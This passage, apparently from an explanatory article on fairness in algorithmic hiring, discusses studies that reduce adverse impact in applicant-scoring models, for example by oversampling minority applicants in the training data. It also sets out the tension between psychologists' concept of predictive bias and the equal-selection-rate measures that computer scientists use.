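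But steady validity does not rule out predictive bias, as the half-weight model showed. In summarizing their results, Rottman and colleagues discuss group differences and validity but not predictive bias. If men really do perform worse than women who give the same interview answers, removing "my husband" also makes the model overpredict men's performance more. If the men's lower ratings come from prejudice, removing the phrase makes the model more accurate.

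Hickman and colleagues changed the training data instead of the model. They had interview transcripts and questionnaire results from 2,501 applicants to a service company, which had passed 60 per cent of White, 46 per cent of Black and 37 per cent of Hispanic applicants to the next hiring stage. Before training a model to reproduce these decisions, they duplicated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated artificial ones, until the groups' pass rates reached a chosen ratio. The ratios ran from 0.6 to 1.4, with a ratio above 1 meaning that minority applicants passed more often than White ones. They trained 9,702 models.

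Oversampling works much like the λ term. The extra successful applicants raise the pass rate most among people whose answers are typical of Black or Hispanic applicants, so the model raises its predictions for everyone who answers that way. If answers are only weakly related to group membership, oversampling has little effect on the predictions. For models that used only the questionnaires, raising the adverse impact ratio in the training data from 0.6 to 1.4 raised the ratio in the model's selections by only 0.11 to 0.16. Removing adverse impact from the training data also tended to lower accuracy slightly.

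Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions, not with later job performance. The best models agreed with about 70 per cent of those decisions, compared with 51 per cent for a model that rejected everybody. A small loss of agreement could be an improvement or a real loss, depending on whether the old decisions were unfair or sound. Hickman and colleagues scored the models on accuracy and selection rates. They had no performance ratings, so they could not test for predictive bias, which they mention only in a footnote that repeats the traditional position.

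*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for reducing algorithmic bias, found that computer scientists rarely refer to measurement bias or predictive bias as psychologists define them, although many of their fairness measures correspond to one or the other. They often use "bias" to mean a difference between groups' average scores. A "debiased" model may therefore be one whose scores differ less between groups, and it may be more biased than before by the psychologists' definition. The review also notes that both the *Standards* and the SIOP *Principles* reject equal outcomes as a definition of fairness but treat unequal outcomes as a reason to look harder for bias.

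Zhang and colleagues considered requiring a model to be free of predictive bias as well as limiting its adverse impact. An algorithm can handle several constraints at once, but satisfying both may mean hiring people who are expected to perform worse, or may be impossible with the tests available. In the linear example, only two weightings of the tests give unbiased predictions: the plain model's weights, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.41, and the ability test alone, with a ratio of about 0.31. The employer could avoid the conflict only by finding new predictors that have smaller group gaps and improve predictions of performance.

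An employer that adjusts its model anyway can measure the effect on predictive bias if it has enough data. Koenig and colleagues, for example, tested their interview-scoring model on 290 employees, too few to reliably detect an overprediction of 0.25. Satisfying the four-fifths rule created that much overprediction in the linear example.
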